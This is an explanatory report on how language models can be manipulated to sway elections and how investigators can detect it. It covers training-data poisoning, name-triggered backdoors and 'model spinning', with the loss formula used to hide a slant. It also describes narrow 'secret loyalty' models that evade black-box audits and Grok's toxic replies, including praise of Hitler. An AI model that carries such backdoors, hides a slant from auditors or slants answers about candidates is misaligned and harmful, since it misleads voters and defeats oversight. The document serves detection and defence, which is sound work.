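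Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested whether planted text could change a model's answers without a trigger. They planted dialogues that always favoured one product over its rival or got a factual comparison wrong, for example that California is larger than Texas. The planted text made up 0.1 percent of 100 billion training tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The bias survived fine-tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but a backdoor meant to disable safety refusals did not.

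Graf and colleagues ran a similar experiment on three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models from scratch with planted text that favoured one company in each pair. They checked, on 20 new comparisons per pair, whether the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. An unbiased model would do so in about 50 percent of comparisons.

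At the highest dose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 71.5 percent, 19 points higher than a clean model's 52.5 percent. After both models were fine-tuned on chat and safety examples that contained no planted text, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The table shows the shift in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Planted text 0.001% of tokens: before fine-tuning | After | Planted text 0.1% of tokens: before fine-tuning | After |
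|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The test had so few questions that a difference of 2 or 3 points could be chance. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, a middle dose of 0.01 percent left a shift of 3.3 points after fine-tuning, which was larger than the shift left by the highest dose.

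The lowest dose, 0.001 percent, is the most useful one to compare with the 250-document result because the amounts of text are similar. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or 40 per parameter, so 0.001 percent is about 520,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' documents contained 420,000 tokens and reliably produced gibberish. Here, a similar amount of text shifted a preference by 11 points before fine-tuning and by about 2 points afterwards.

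If a 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, 520,000 tokens would take around 10,000 surviving comments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13 percent, someone would have to try to place comments on nearly 8 million pages. The result would be a barely measurable preference in a small chatbot, and none of the three pairs involved a politician.

### Larger models

At the same percentage in the table, larger models received more planted text because they trained on more text overall, so it is clearer to compare models that received similar amounts. At 0.01 percent, the 65-million-parameter model trained on roughly 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points before fine-tuning. At 0.001 percent, the 709-million-parameter model trained on roughly 280,000 planted tokens and shifted by 11.1 points, although its training data was about eleven times as large. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that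 extra clean data does little to weaken the effect of planted text.

Fine-tuning removed more of the shift in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. If the trend continued, a leading chatbot would keep almost none of it, but leading chatbots are far larger than any of these models, and companies fine-tune them differently. Zhang and colleagues found a lasting bias in models with 7 billion parameters, which does not fit the trend. Their models were trained on more planted text, which may explain part of the difference.

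Fine-tuning also protects only people who use the fine-tuned version. Some developers release the base model, the version before fine-tuning, and anyone who builds directly on it could get the full shift.

### Less-used languages

The same amount of planted text makes up a larger share of the training data in a language with few web pages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media pages in FineWeb, a large open dataset drawn from Common Crawl. State media accounted for 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, but 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages. These figures include independent public broadcasters, but around 60 percent of the state media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian came from government-controlled outlets. Most of this text is ordinary publishing, not necessarily written for AI models, but it shows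 that a few publishers can supply a large part of a model's training text in a language with few web pages.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2, an older Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on other Chinese news and random Chinese web pages shifted the answers the same way, but less strongly, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text in general.

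The researchers also compared chatbot answers across 37 countries and found that answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the media were less free. They think this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. If so, the models would not meet the definition of manipulated, even though a voter might read the same slanted answer that a manipulated model would give.

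A locally adapted model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) examines models for post-Soviet languages exposed to Russian disinformation. It found that the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the prompt format mattered more than whether a model was nominally Ukrainian or Russian in orientation.

### Testing for memorised text

Most companies do not publish their training data, so an investigator may have to look for traces of it in the model. The usual test is to give the model the opening of a distinctive passage and see whether it continues with the original wording. A long exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

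A test that uses short phrases needs a comparison group, because a model may guess a familiar ending. Waight and colleagues picked 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, gave commercial models the first ten words and counted how often they supplied the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. They completed common phrases from the Chinese web no more often. The researchers also checked that the state media phrases were not more predictable. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and found much higher completion rates.

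Text published after the model's training data ends is another good control. If the model seems to have memorized such text, it must be guessing, or the investigator has the wrong date.

A successful completion shows that the model trained on the passage or a copy of it, but not which website the text came from. It also does not show that the model would repeat the claim to a voter, because a model can recite the rest of a propaganda article from its first sentence and still reject the claim when asked about it. A failed completion is weaker evidence, since a model can learn a claim from many pages without memorising any of them word for word.

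### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

In an audit published in April 2026, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for known propaganda and then tested one model for memorised text. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. The Pravda network has kept publishing, and by November 2026 CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) covered more than 15 million articles in 47 languages.

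Forty thousand pages would be 0.002 percent of a single monthly crawl, and they are spread over several crawls. The Pravda pages cover many different stories, so any one claim gets a much smaller dose than that. The total may seem close to the lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but the planted text there repeated a single preference.

DFRLab ran the memory test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chat fine-tuning. The researchers gave it the first sentence of a January 2023 RT article that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023, which probably helped the model memorize it.

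Other operations left little or no trace. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media, built many of its pages with JavaScript, so Common Crawl saved them without their content, as it does with ads. The model did reproduce a press release for a Chinese state television documentary that Glassbridge sites had published in a form the crawler could read. But press releases appear on many sites, so the model may have learned it elsewhere.

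DFRLab's own caveats support a narrower claim than its conclusion that "LLM training data has already been compromised". Developers filter Common Crawl before training on it, so an article in the archive may not be in a model's training data. DFRLab also could not properly test whether any model had learned from the network's articles, because the training data of the model it examined ends in December 2023, before the network published most of them. The RT article is good evidence that Russian state propaganda reached one major model, but RT is an openly Russian outlet with a large audience, so a crawler could find the article without anyone planting it.

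The audit therefore shows that web crawls have collected a growing number of pages from the Pravda network, but not that those pages are in a model's weights or have changed an answer. Testing an open base model with more recent training data could settle whether the pages are in its weights.

### False text that needs no trigger

A falsehood in training data can affect more than a model's answers to direct questions. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false text and traced its effects on the models' summaries and decisions.

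Tian and Rizoiu ran an experiment with Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons, and charged 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. The researchers trained one set of models on the false posts, another on corrected versions and a third on unrelated text, then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

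The models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on unrelated text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave 183 as the number, and others gave 133, 18 or 13. An investigator who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

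The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text used the correct number, 24, but called the cases "arrests for arson", 58 percent of the answers still claimed arson arrests. When it used the false number but described the charges correctly, none of the answers claimed this. An audit should therefore look for the accusation in any wording and with any number.

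In another experiment, the researchers taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8 percent of the time. The researchers also had the models play a game in which a fixed rule picked one of eight cities based on the model's yes-or-no answers. The game picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthfully trained models. When trained on fewer false statements, some models answered the direct question correctly, but their answers in the game still led to a wrong city. An audit that only asks directly about the planted fact can therefore overstate the damage or miss it.

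These results come from a laboratory study of one family of false claims. The false bushfire posts made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens, far more than anyone is known to have planted about an election. The results are still a good reason to test a suspect model with open-ended requests, such as a briefing on a candidate, as well as with direct questions.

### Filtering and provenance

Developers can remove planted text most easily before training, usually by blocking sites known for propaganda. The developers of the TildeOpen model did this and also filtered Russian text by topic. *TildeOpen LLM* explains that Russian law suppresses some opinions, so web pages from Russia on subjects such as LGBT rights tend to reflect the state's view even when no propagandist wrote them.

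A blocklist of known government and news sites misses copies of state-coordinated media posted on other sites. In a widely used open dataset, Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared long passages with such media, and only 12 percent came from a known government or news site. Searching for matching passages would catch many of the others, but a developer needs the original text to do this.

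Checking what each page says is harder. For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of Russian propaganda narratives, then measured how well different programs could do the same. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged pages that are correct with the share of relevant pages that the program finds. Smaller language models often flagged pages that merely discussed a narrative. A filter with that fault could delete fact-checks, which are the most important pages to keep in the training data.

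Checking examples one at a time can also miss poisoned examples that work only in combination with clean ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned fine-tuning examples could fail to create a backdoor on its own but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger was the relevant feature. A developer who tests a suspicious batch separately and finds no effect may therefore be wrong to approve it.

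Provenance checks examine where text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software separate comments from the main article, so that developers can drop the comments or filter them more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare saved versions of a page to find text added later. If they keep provenance records, they can trace a planted text to its source and find out which versions of the model they trained on it.

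Developers could measure how well their defences work by planting harmless backdoors themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose adding these to large training runs at different doses and checking which ones remain in the finished model. This would provide evidence about full-sized models, which the published experiments lack.

Filtering also works better when good text remains in the data. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of English state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Part of that change comes from applying 2025 ratings to earlier years, but with 2022 ratings the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent. The last jump happened mainly because independent publishers blocked crawlers. In June 2026, American news publishers told Common Crawl to stop copying their sites and delete the copies it had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common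 Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). They have a legitimate interest in controlling their work, but without them a larger share of the text comes from publishers who want crawlers to copy everything.

### Is retraining the only cure?

The experiments suggest that DFRLab goes too far in arguing that once a model has learned harmful content, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". In Graf and colleagues' largest model, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference, even though the fine-tuning examples were not chosen to correct it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

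Further training on clean text does not always help, though. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models further on text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers giving a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals worked much better. After it, models whose original training had replaced the true statements with false ones again preferred the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons.

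In the game, however, those corrected models picked the right city only 10.8 percent of the time, no better than chance. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4 percent after the same correction, and models that had seen them alongside the true ones scored 82.7 percent. That last case is closer to an attack through the web, where an outsider can add false pages but usually cannot delete the true ones.

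Retraining without the planted text is still the surest way to remove its influence, but the developer must first find the text and its copies, or the new model may learn the same falsehood. Retraining may also not finish before the election. If time is short, the developer can fine-tune the current model on accurate statements about the planted claim and remove the text from the next model's training data. Before releasing the corrected version, the developer should ask it for briefings and comparisons that involve the claim, because its answers to direct questions may become accurate before these do.

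## Detecting a model trained to slant or insult when a name appears

Investigators cannot always find manipulation by searching the training data, because the developer may keep the data private, or someone may have edited the weights directly, which leaves no trace in the data. In those cases, they have to look for it in the model's behaviour. If a person's name triggers a backdoor, the model may become flattering, hostile or insulting about that person alone.

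*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) introduced this attack and called it model spinning. Earlier backdoors in text models produced a fixed output, such as a wrong label or a set phrase, which looked out of place. A spun model still does its job, such as summarising a news article, but of the many acceptable summaries it produces one that suits the attacker.

One test article was a BBC story about a lion that escaped from a South African park. The ordinary model wrote a plain summary. When the article contained the trigger, a model trained to insult called the animal "a lazy lion", and one trained to praise called it "a badass lion". The rest of each sentence was normal.

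### How training balances the two goals

Training software works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from its target. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added four losses together. Simplified, their formula is:

loss = α × (task, no name) + (1 − α) × (slant, name) + (1/c) × [α × (task, name) + (1 − α) × (no slant, no name)]

The first term is high when the model summarises ordinary articles badly. The second is high when an article contains the name but the summary lacks the attacker's slant. The two terms in square brackets hide the change by penalising poor summaries of articles that contain the name and slanted summaries of articles that don't. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the ordinary task and the slant. The number c, usually 4 in these experiments, reduces the weight of the two bracketed terms.

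A second model, such as a sentiment classifier, checks whether the output has the slant, so the attacker does not need a collection of biased articles about the target. The method worked about as well with "Mark De Man", a name taken from a list of joke names, as with "Twitter", so a little-known candidate could also be a target.

When the researchers removed the hiding terms, almost every summary with the trigger counted as positive, but those summaries no longer shared any words with a proper one. With the terms in place, the changes were smaller and the text stayed readable. The table gives the share of summaries that a classifier put in each category.

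| Attacker's goal | Original model | Spun model, trigger present | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | +24.1 |
| Negative | 58.8% | 73.6% | +14.8 |
| Toxic | 31.3% | 48.9% | +17.6 |
| Insulting | 8.0% | 21.4% | +13.4 |

The increases are more meaningful than the levels, because the classifier is crude enough to label nearly a third of ordinary BBC summaries toxic. The attack also failed often. About a third of the summaries from the model trained to praise were still not positive, partly because some news is too grim to summarise positively.

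Without the trigger, the model spun for praise wrote positive summaries 40.3 percent of the time, almost the same as the original.

### Why quality scores miss it

The usual quality score for summaries is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. On articles with the trigger, ROUGE-1, which counts only single words, fell from 41.7 to 40.2 for the model trained to praise and to 40.3 for the one trained to be toxic. A drop of about 1.5 points could pass for an ordinary difference between two versions of a model.

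An insult barely changes a summary's ROUGE score, because one added adjective hardly affects the word overlap with the reference summary. The summary with the "lazy lion" scored higher than the original model's summary of the same article, 56.2 against 47.6, because it was shorter and closer to the BBC's wording. In normal use, a drop would be even harder to see, since few articles in a standard test set mention any one candidate and their scores are averaged with all the others.

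### What newer models do

The models in the 2021 experiments are tiny by current standards, and none was a chatbot. The main summariser, BART-base, has 140 million parameters, and the researchers trained each model on a single graphics card in about a day. A version with 406 million parameters gave similar results.

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tried several attacks on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a 2023 model. They trained it to slant its answers about Joe Biden, abortion or OpenAI, and had another AI model rate the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. After the most effective attack, answers about Biden scored between 0.39 and 0.53, and the model did as well as before on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. A cruder attack also raised negativity, but some versions of it cut the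 exam score from 0.46 to about 0.2, a drop that any routine test would catch.

Praise was much harder to add than hostility. The best attack lowered the negativity score only from 0.13 to 0.10, probably because the chatbot was already positive about almost everything. An investigator with limited time should therefore look for hostility first.

A model can show favouritism in what it recommends even if its tone hardly changes. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), researchers told one model to love Ronald Reagan and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer with a detectable reference to Reagan and trained other models on the rest, including GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025. They then asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite". GPT-4.1 named Reagan 64 percent of the time, even after a filter designed with full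 knowledge of the attack had removed more examples. Models trained on clean data almost never named him.

Across 30 public figures, the effect was stronger in larger models. It also depended on the percentage of planted examples in the fine-tuning data, unlike the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, which needed a roughly fixed number of examples. In most experiments, every example came from the model strongly biased in favor of the target, so an outsider who can add only a few examples to a large dataset would probably produce a much weaker effect.

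*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) is the study closest to an election setting. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters to encourage political violence or sabotage, but only when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. The models did this in about 70 percent of conversations that met both conditions, and in at most 1 percent when the researchers substituted a different politician.

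The attack works on models far larger than those of 2021, at least in the laboratory. These experiments did not include the leading chatbots of late 2026.

### How an altered model could reach voters

Most organisations that offer a chatbot do not train their own model. Many download one from a public repository such as Hugging Face and adapt it. Fendley and colleagues report that the four most popular models there had been downloaded more than 250 million times in total. A campaign group or a local news site could run an altered copy without knowing it.

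For *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent.

That comparison shows less than it seems to, because ToxiGen tests how models handle hate speech and has little to do with astronauts. Huynh and Hardouin also changed only one fact in PoisonGPT and did not add a backdoor that slanted its answers about a person. Their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a product for proving where models come from, so it stood to benefit from the alarm. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two revealed what they had done. In a Motherboard report that the AI Incident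 Database reproduces, Huynh said the model was unlikely to have been used in a real product.

Criminals have since used the same repositories to spread ordinary malware. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* describes a Hugging Face repository that installed a program to steal browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly identical code. A virus scanner can catch this attack because the harmful part is a program, but it would not catch a slant trained into a model, because the slant exists only in the weights.

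Further fine-tuning by the organisation that downloads the model may weaken a slant without removing it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took a summariser trained to be positive when a trigger appears and trained it again on clean articles. With the trigger present, the share of positive summaries fell from about 65 percent to 44.8 percent, still 3.6 points above the original model. When they instead slanted a general model before it was trained to summarise, an increase of 6.4 points remained. The most durable method was to add a slanted model's summaries to another developer's training data. This left an increase of 12.5 points, but the summaries made up more than a quarter of the data.

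Fine-tuning can itself trigger a backdoor, as in an attack by Gloaguen and colleagues that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites. Such a model could pass every test when downloaded and change only after its new owner fine-tunes it, so the owner needs to test the fine-tuned version as well.

### Swapping the names on the ballot

A backdoor meant to affect an election needs a trigger that voters naturally mention. A random string of characters would be almost impossible to find by guessing, but it would be of little use against voters because they would never type it. The most obvious triggers are the names on the ballot, which election officials publish weeks in advance. The investigator should test these names, along with surnames alone, nicknames, common misspellings, party names and any ballot measures.

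Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test that works with such a list and needs only the model's answers. The tester puts each name into the same set of texts, runs them through the model and measures how much the output changes. They tried it with 40 company names on three models that had "Twitter" as their trigger, and it identified the trigger each time. It also gave a high score to "Facebook", probably because the model represents the two names similarly.

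For an election, the investigator collects several hundred news passages in which any candidate's name would make sense. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) prepared sentences for this kind of name swap in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They dropped those that a new name would make false, such as one that calls the person "US President", and wrote male and female versions of the rest. The investigator then asks the model to summarise each passage with each name, in a new conversation every time. A classifier or human raters mark the hostile summaries without seeing the names.

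Suppose nine candidates are running, and the shares of hostile summaries are 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 14, 15, 16 and 31 percent. (The figures are invented.) The median is 14. The distances from the median are 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 17, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 2. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's anomaly index is:

index = (score − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

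The candidate with 31 percent has an index of 17 / 2.97, or 5.7, and the next highest has 0.7. The researchers treat anything above 2.24 as suspicious. The index uses medians because one extreme score would pull an average towards itself and partly hide the target.

Some clean names will exceed the threshold by chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one clean name in 80 will do so, and a test of 400 candidates would wrongly flag about five. The investigator should test the flagged names again on new passages before accusing anyone.

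The index does not work for a race with two candidates, because the median lies halfway between their scores and the higher score always gets an index of 0.67, however large the gap. Many American races have only two serious candidates, so the investigator has to add other names for comparison, such as politicians from other states and invented people.

An attacker who expects this test can train the model to change its answers less when the name appears, but in the 2021 experiments that also weakened the slant. A narrower trigger is a more serious problem. In Lamerton and Roger's models, the behaviour appeared only when the politician came up and the user had extreme views. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never exposed it with any of the five basic techniques they tried. Even when they knew the name, they succeeded in at most 17 percent of attempts, and often in none.

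The investigator should vary the situation as well as the name. The same question could come from an undecided voter, an angry supporter or someone who asks how to help a campaign. Testing ten names in 20 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, takes 4,000 conversations. Automated tools make that feasible for one contest, but not for every contest in a country.

Auditors also need to swap names to show that a model is loyal to one particular politician, because a model can look loyal without being trained to be. When Lamerton and Roger gave auditors both the politician and the triggering situation, even a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was not trained to be loyal produced answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of conversations. A small model may go along with an extreme user. With the trained 7-billion-parameter model, five simpler techniques found apparent loyalty in 18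 percent of attempts for the real target, compared with 4 to 8 percent for four other politicians.

### False alarms from ordinary political bias

Even models that nobody has tampered with treat politicians differently. Elbouanani and colleagues put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, what sentiment each sentence expressed towards the person. The name should not have affected the answer, because the rest of the sentence determined it, but it did in every combination of model and language. The models rated the same sentences as more favourable when they named politicians of the left and centre, and as less favourable when they named those of the right and far right. The bias was stronger in larger models, and stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

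*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that models changed their votes on identical motions depending on which party the prompt named as the sponsor. Support fell more strongly and consistently for disliked parties than it rose for others. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) audited sixteen models using about 1.9 billion data points and found that naming a country can also shift an answer.

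A far-right candidate could therefore stand out in a name-swap test of a perfectly clean model. To allow for this, the investigator can run the same test on similar politicians who are not on the ballot, and repeat everything on a reference model, ideally a verified copy of the model from which the suspect was made:

unexplained gap = (candidate − similar politicians, suspect model) − (candidate − similar politicians, reference model)

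Suppose the suspect model writes hostile summaries for 31 percent of passages about the candidate and 18 percent of those about similar politicians, a gap of 13 points. The reference model's figures are 19 and 17 percent, a gap of 2 points. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 11 points unexplained. Ordinary bias against the far right cannot account for them, because that bias would affect the similar politicians too.

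The calculation misses an attack on a whole party, because such an attack raises both figures in the suspect model together. An imprecise attack on one person can do the same. Lamerton and Roger trained one model without examples that taught it to ignore other politicians, and it activated for the wrong person in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly for politicians similar to the target. The investigator should therefore also compare the party averages between the two models.

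*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) finds that models adjust their political answers to the person they appear to be talking to. If a question about one candidate sounds like a supporter's and a question about the other sounds like a critic's, the test measures how the model flatters the asker, so two versions of a prompt should differ only in the name.

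Even a large unexplained gap does not prove intent, because a developer might have fine-tuned the model on news from a month when one candidate was in a scandal. Records of the fine-tuning data, or a copy of the weights from before the change, are better evidence of what happened.

### Looking inside the weights

An investigator who has the model's files can search for a backdoor without guessing which name triggers it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three signs of tampering. A model with a backdoor gives unusually high weight to the trigger and almost none to the rest of the prompt. It tends to reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor, often including the trigger. It also usually reacts to incomplete versions of the trigger, which makes the search easier. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14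 billion parameters and reports few false alarms.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft says that triggers with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct. This seriously limits the scanner here, because a spun model writes a different slanted answer each time.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. They first train the clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models then differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In one test, the backdoor responded to people who were obsessed with Harry Potter, and the models also differed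 markedly on ordinary questions about Harry Potter. If the same holds for politicians, general questions about a candidate could reveal a backdoor with a much narrower trigger.

The method flagged all eight models with backdoors, although none had more than about 9 billion parameters. The researchers also tried it on two Chinese models in public use, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek. Questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China stood out clearly in Qwen and only faintly in DeepSeek. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that the comparison cannot show whether anyone installed this behaviour on purpose.

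### Has anyone found one in an election?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a model with a backdoor tied to a candidate's name in a real election. *PoisonGPT* (September 2025), an article by the security company Barracuda, said that nobody had confirmed any case of malicious actors releasing a poisoned model to the public. The 2026 studies by Microsoft, Das and colleagues, and Lamerton and Roger do not report one either. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves or used models that other researchers had prepared.

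Researchers have demonstrated name-triggered models, but voters are not known to have encountered one. This is only weak evidence that no such model is in use, because outsiders cannot scan the weights of closed chatbots, and basic audits miss narrow backdoors even when researchers know one is there. But attackers also have easier options, such as changing a system prompt or publishing false pages.

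### Repairing or replacing the model

The first check is whether the organisation is running the model it thinks it is. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the files, and anyone who downloads the files can recalculate it. If the codes differ, the files are not the same. This check would have exposed PoisonGPT, as would a careful look at the repository's name. But a matching fingerprint shows only that nobody changed the files after the developer published them. It does not protect against a dishonest developer, and Das and colleagues argue that in political manipulation the developer may well be the attacker.

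Outsiders cannot easily check how a developer trained a model. Huynh and Hardouin point out that even with the full data and code, random variation in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights. Signed records of the data and training steps are the realistic alternative. If the fine-tuning data still exists, it is worth searching. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the worst rating were planted. When about one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the worst rating was. The method would probably miss the innocuous-looking answers in the Reagan experiment, where no filter caught more than 6 percent of them.

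Removing a backdoor from a model is possible but has drawbacks. Das and colleagues tested two methods. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model to make its internal activity more regular. It left much of the negative slant from the strongest attack in place and lowered exam scores. In some models with a positive slant, it overcorrected and made the answers more negative than they had originally been, which in an election would replace one bias with another. CleanGen runs a clean model alongside the suspect one and replaces suspicious words as they appear. It worked better and hardly affected exam scores, but it needs memory for two models. It also requires a trustworthy clean model, which the operator could simply use instead of the suspect one.

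It may become possible to repair a manipulated model more precisely by turning off the internal features that cause the unwanted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German, and found features that could be turned off to suppress the switch. The features that best detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour, so finding a trigger inside a model does not always show how to disable it. Nobody has shown that this method works for a political slant.

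Replacing a flagged model is the safer choice during a campaign. AI News notes that Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but does not remove them, and that the main option for a flagged model is to discard it. The operator should keep a copy as evidence, install verified weights from the original developer and repeat any fine-tuning with checked data. Before voters use the replacement, the operator should rerun the name-swap test with the same passages and some new ones.

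## Tracing a burst of toxic answers to changed instructions or inputs

A slant trained into a model's weights normally lasts until somebody retrains or replaces the model, so a burst of toxic answers that stops within hours is more likely to come from a change in the text the model receives. Someone at the operator may have edited the system prompt, or outsiders may have added text to the posts and web pages that the software passes to the model. The investigator should first check whether there was a burst, because people share a chatbot's worst replies and ignore the ordinary ones.

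Most of the public evidence comes from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops. Anyone on X, the social network Musk also owns, can tag Grok in a conversation, and it replies in the same public thread.

### What toxicity classifiers measure

To build a toxicity classifier, developers have people label many comments and train a program on the labels. The program then scores each new text from 0 to 1 for overall toxicity and for categories such as insults and threats. The investigator chooses a threshold and counts the texts that score above it. A lower threshold catches more toxic text but also flags more harmless text.

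Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, ran the open-source classifier Detoxify on Grok's public replies from March to early October 2025. They set the threshold for flagging a reply at 0.9 for most categories, 0.6 for obscenity and 0.66 for sexually explicit text. Detoxify flagged 366 replies, or 0.09 percent: 150 for obscenity, 117 for general toxicity, 63 for insults and 36 for sexual content. It flagged none as threats or attacks on people's identity, such as their religion or ethnicity.

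That zero is surprising because the period includes July 8, 2025, when Grok praised Hitler. Missing posts are one probable reason. The researchers call their rate a conservative lower bound because X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. They had also halved their sampling in July, to about 150 conversations every six hours, so they would have collected only about 400 from the 16-hour incident.

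The classifier may also have missed some toxic replies. A calm sentence can recommend Hitler or hint at Jewish surnames without a slur or a swear word. The procedure checked for identity attacks only when a reply scored above 0.9 for general toxicity, so a politely worded attack could score too low to be checked.

Classifiers also flag harmless text. One user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy for flood victims in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words. The reply was full of swearing but insulted nobody.

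False alarms matter most when toxic replies are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of toxic replies and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. (The figures are invented.) If 100 of 100,000 replies are toxic, it flags 80 of them along with about 500 harmless ones, so only 14 percent of the flags are correct. If 5,000 are toxic, it flags 4,000 of them and 475 harmless ones, and 89 percent of the flags are correct. The investigator can correct for both kinds of error:

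true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the first example, that gives (0.58 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5), or 0.1 percent, the correct rate. To estimate the two error rates, human raters must label a random sample of unflagged replies as well as the flagged ones. Migliarini and colleagues had three people review all 366 flagged replies, which can reveal false alarms but not the toxic replies that Detoxify missed.

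### Comparing a suspect period with a normal one

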